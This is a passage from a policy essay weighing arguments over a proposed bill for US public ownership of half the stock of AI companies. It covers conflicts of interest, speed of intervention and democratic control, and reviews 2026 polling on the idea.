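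Critics on the right make a similar point about fairness between companies. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn of a government that is "simultaneously regulator, shareholder and policymaker". When the Treasury owned shares in General Motors and Chrysler after the 2008 financial crisis, both companies faced political lobbying over which dealerships and factories to close. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, predicts cronyism. *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make George Orwell blush* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he would instead fix the tax code and let people buy shares once the companies are listed. Buying shares is not a realistic answer for most people. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby says that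 the poorer half of Americans own only 2.5 per cent of the country's wealth.

Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project replies that the critics contradict each other. Some say a state that owns companies will regulate them too little because it wants the profits, and others say it will interfere too much because officials have no money at stake. He thinks the outcome depends on what the officials want. That is true, but both criticisms can be right about the same government, as they were about Brazil's handling of Petrobras. An American government could be lax about a safety rule that threatened the share price and still pressure a company over what its chatbot said about the president.

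The conflict of interest also grows with the size of the government's stake. The federal government already takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profits. Owning half the stock would raise its total share of those profits to about 60 per cent, while a 5 per cent stake would raise it to only 25. A tax on data centres' energy would also create a conflict, because it would bring in more money when AI used more electricity.

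Governments also help companies they own for reasons that have little to do with revenue, and even a passive stake can lead officials to promote a company's products. Mallaby recounts a New York Times report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned technology executives and urged them to consider buying from Intel after the government became a shareholder.

Both sides also cite the Trump administration's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after which Anthropic suspended access to them for all users. Huddleston and DeHaven think government ownership would add further uncertainty to this kind of power. Bruenig concludes nearly the opposite, that private ownership did not protect the company from the state. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the episode should persuade AI companies to prefer a law with clear rules.

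Bruenig is more convincing in this exchange, but his point weakens one argument for the bill. If the government can stop a model without owning shares, it would need another reason to own them, such as the income or a say in what the company builds.

### Quick intervention and democratic control

Bruenig answers that ownership allows quick and specific decisions, while a new law or regulation can take years. His examples are the Tennessee Valley Authority's cancelled outsourcing and the U.S. Steel plant in Illinois that Trump kept open with the golden share. He calls the outsourcing cancellation the most momentous thing Trump has done with the companies the state already owned, but he overlooks the two coal plants that the authority's new board kept open in 2026.

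Neither case is much like Sanders's bill. Trump could act quickly because he alone could dismiss the authority's directors and veto the plant's closure. The bill's seven commissioners, with half the votes, would have to agree among themselves and then persuade others. Losing some speed is a reasonable trade-off for making the power harder to abuse.

The trade lawyer Simon Lester doubts the result would be democratic. In *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty*, on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, he expects "strong bureaucratic oversight", with a few government experts making technical decisions largely out of public view. He would prefer comprehensive regulation, though he concedes legislators may not be able to provide it yet. He also thinks Europeans who already worry about ChatGPT would trust it less if the US government owned part of OpenAI. Todd Tucker,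 who is sympathetic to public stakes, told him that any country could demand shares as a condition of operating there, but that a lasting system would have to divide the claims between countries; if two governments each took half of OpenAI, nothing would be left for its investors.

Some on the left share Lester's doubt. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that public ownership does not guarantee democracy, and that workers whose jobs are at risk may have the most at stake. The bill would give labour one of seven commissioners.

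Wilkins and Tucker argue that voters now have no say in who sits on OpenAI's board or whether the company puts engagement before accuracy in its models. If the public owned shares, parties could campaign on how they would vote them. Wilkins and Tucker admit that a centrist government might defer to managers, and that a Trump-style one might use the shares to enrich the president's family. They propose that Congress oversee how the government votes its shares, as it oversees regulators.

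The bill does not require commissioners to testify to Congress or explain their votes, so a party that promised to use the shares differently would find it hard to show how the commission had used them. Lester is right about the bill as Sanders wrote it, but adding regular hearings and delayed publication of what the public's directors did would answer much of his objection.

### What Americans told pollsters

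Most Americans seem to like the idea. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, in which 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was highest among Democrats, at 82 per cent, but 59 per cent of Republicans also agreed. In a randomly chosen group whose question named Sanders, support was 64 per cent overall and 48 per cent among Republicans. Chance alone might produce an overall difference of about five points between groups of this size. The 11-point drop among Republicans is more likely to be real, though it is based on fewer people.

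Respondents were reacting to a single sentence about an unfamiliar proposal. Verasight sponsored the survey itself, according to the methods page of its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). As Verasight describes it, the stock question did not mention the commission or the risk that a regulator would profit from the companies it regulates. Pollsters could test how firm the support is by giving half of a new sample the main objections first.

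The same respondents agreed more on powers that don't require owning shares. Eighty-one per cent wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky AI system, and 89 per cent wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49 per cent would give the government the final say, 15 per cent would give it to the company, and about a third chose neither.
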